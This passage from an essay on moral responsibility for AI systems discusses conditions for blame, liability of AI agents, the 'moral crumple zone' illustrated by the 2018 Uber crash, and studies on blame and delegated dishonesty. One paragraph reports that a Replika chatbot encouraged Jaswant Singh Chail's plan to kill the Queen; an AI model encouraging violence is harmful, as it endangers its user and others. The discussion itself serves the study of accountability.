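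The capacities come from his earlier work with Pettit, quoted in *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024). An agent can be held responsible if it faces a choice between good and bad options, can understand and get evidence about which is which, and has the control needed to choose between them. Pettit's bin robot meets the three conditions for being an agent but not these further ones, so it can't be blamed for what it does.

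Suppose a courier firm has to decide whether to keep delivering during an ice storm. The firm meets all three conditions because riders may get hurt, its managers can read accident reports and discuss what they owe the riders, and it can close the app. A dispatch program that keeps assigning orders fails the second condition because it cannot judge whether a delivery is worth the risk of injuring a rider.

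A language model is a harder case because it can write a sensible assessment of the danger. Dai grants that it arguably meets all three conditions when it chooses between two texts, but she doubts that it has the relevant control over many of the harms that concern people. In the ice storm, an AI agent might conclude that deliveries should stop but have no command in its harness for stopping them. Engineers could add that command, so this objection depends on the system's design. Dai also discusses the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that an agent must decide according to its own desires. On that view AI isn't an agent, and she recommends regarding it as the outcome of people's political decisions.

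A company also differs from a program in practice because it has money to pay fines and managers who may lose their jobs. If an AI agent with $40 in its wallet causes $10,000 of damage, making it solely liable leaves the victim $9,960 short. Sole liability would also give firms a reason to assign their riskiest work to software that has no money. Krook, too, finds holding AI agents responsible unsatisfying in practice.

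List and Chan and colleagues can both be right: software might some day bear some responsibility of its own, even if attributing agency to it shifts no responsibility away from people. One party's responsibility needn't reduce another's, just as two people who plan a burglary together can both be fully guilty.

In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika chatbot about his plan, and it had encouraged him. Krook thinks a person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but only Chail went to prison.

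### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who doesn't deserve most of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had only limited control over what happened.

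In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture and its weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

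Vasquez bore some of the blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had assigned one person to stay alert for hours beside a system that rarely needed her, a task people are known to do badly. The case fits Elish's description because prosecutors charged only the person in the seat.

People hired by software are in a similar position. In the surveillance example, a neighbour's camera would record the worker with her phone raised, but not the client or the software, so the police would question her first. The reviewer with 2.4 minutes per account could also become a crumple zone if a court held her personally to blame for a wrongful dismissal.

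Experiments give some support to the idea that observers blame machines less than they blame people. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. A jury that reasoned this way would be too lenient towards faulty software whenever a person had also made a mistake, as in Tempe. But people judging a short written story may not behave like jurors who have heard weeks of evidence.

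*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who give the instructions. Participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, and 12 to 16 per cent when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. The study measured cheating, not blame, but it suggests that people find it easier to cause a wrong when they don't have to spell it out. Someone who gives an AI agent a broad goal likewise doesn't have to spell out what the hired worker ends up doing.
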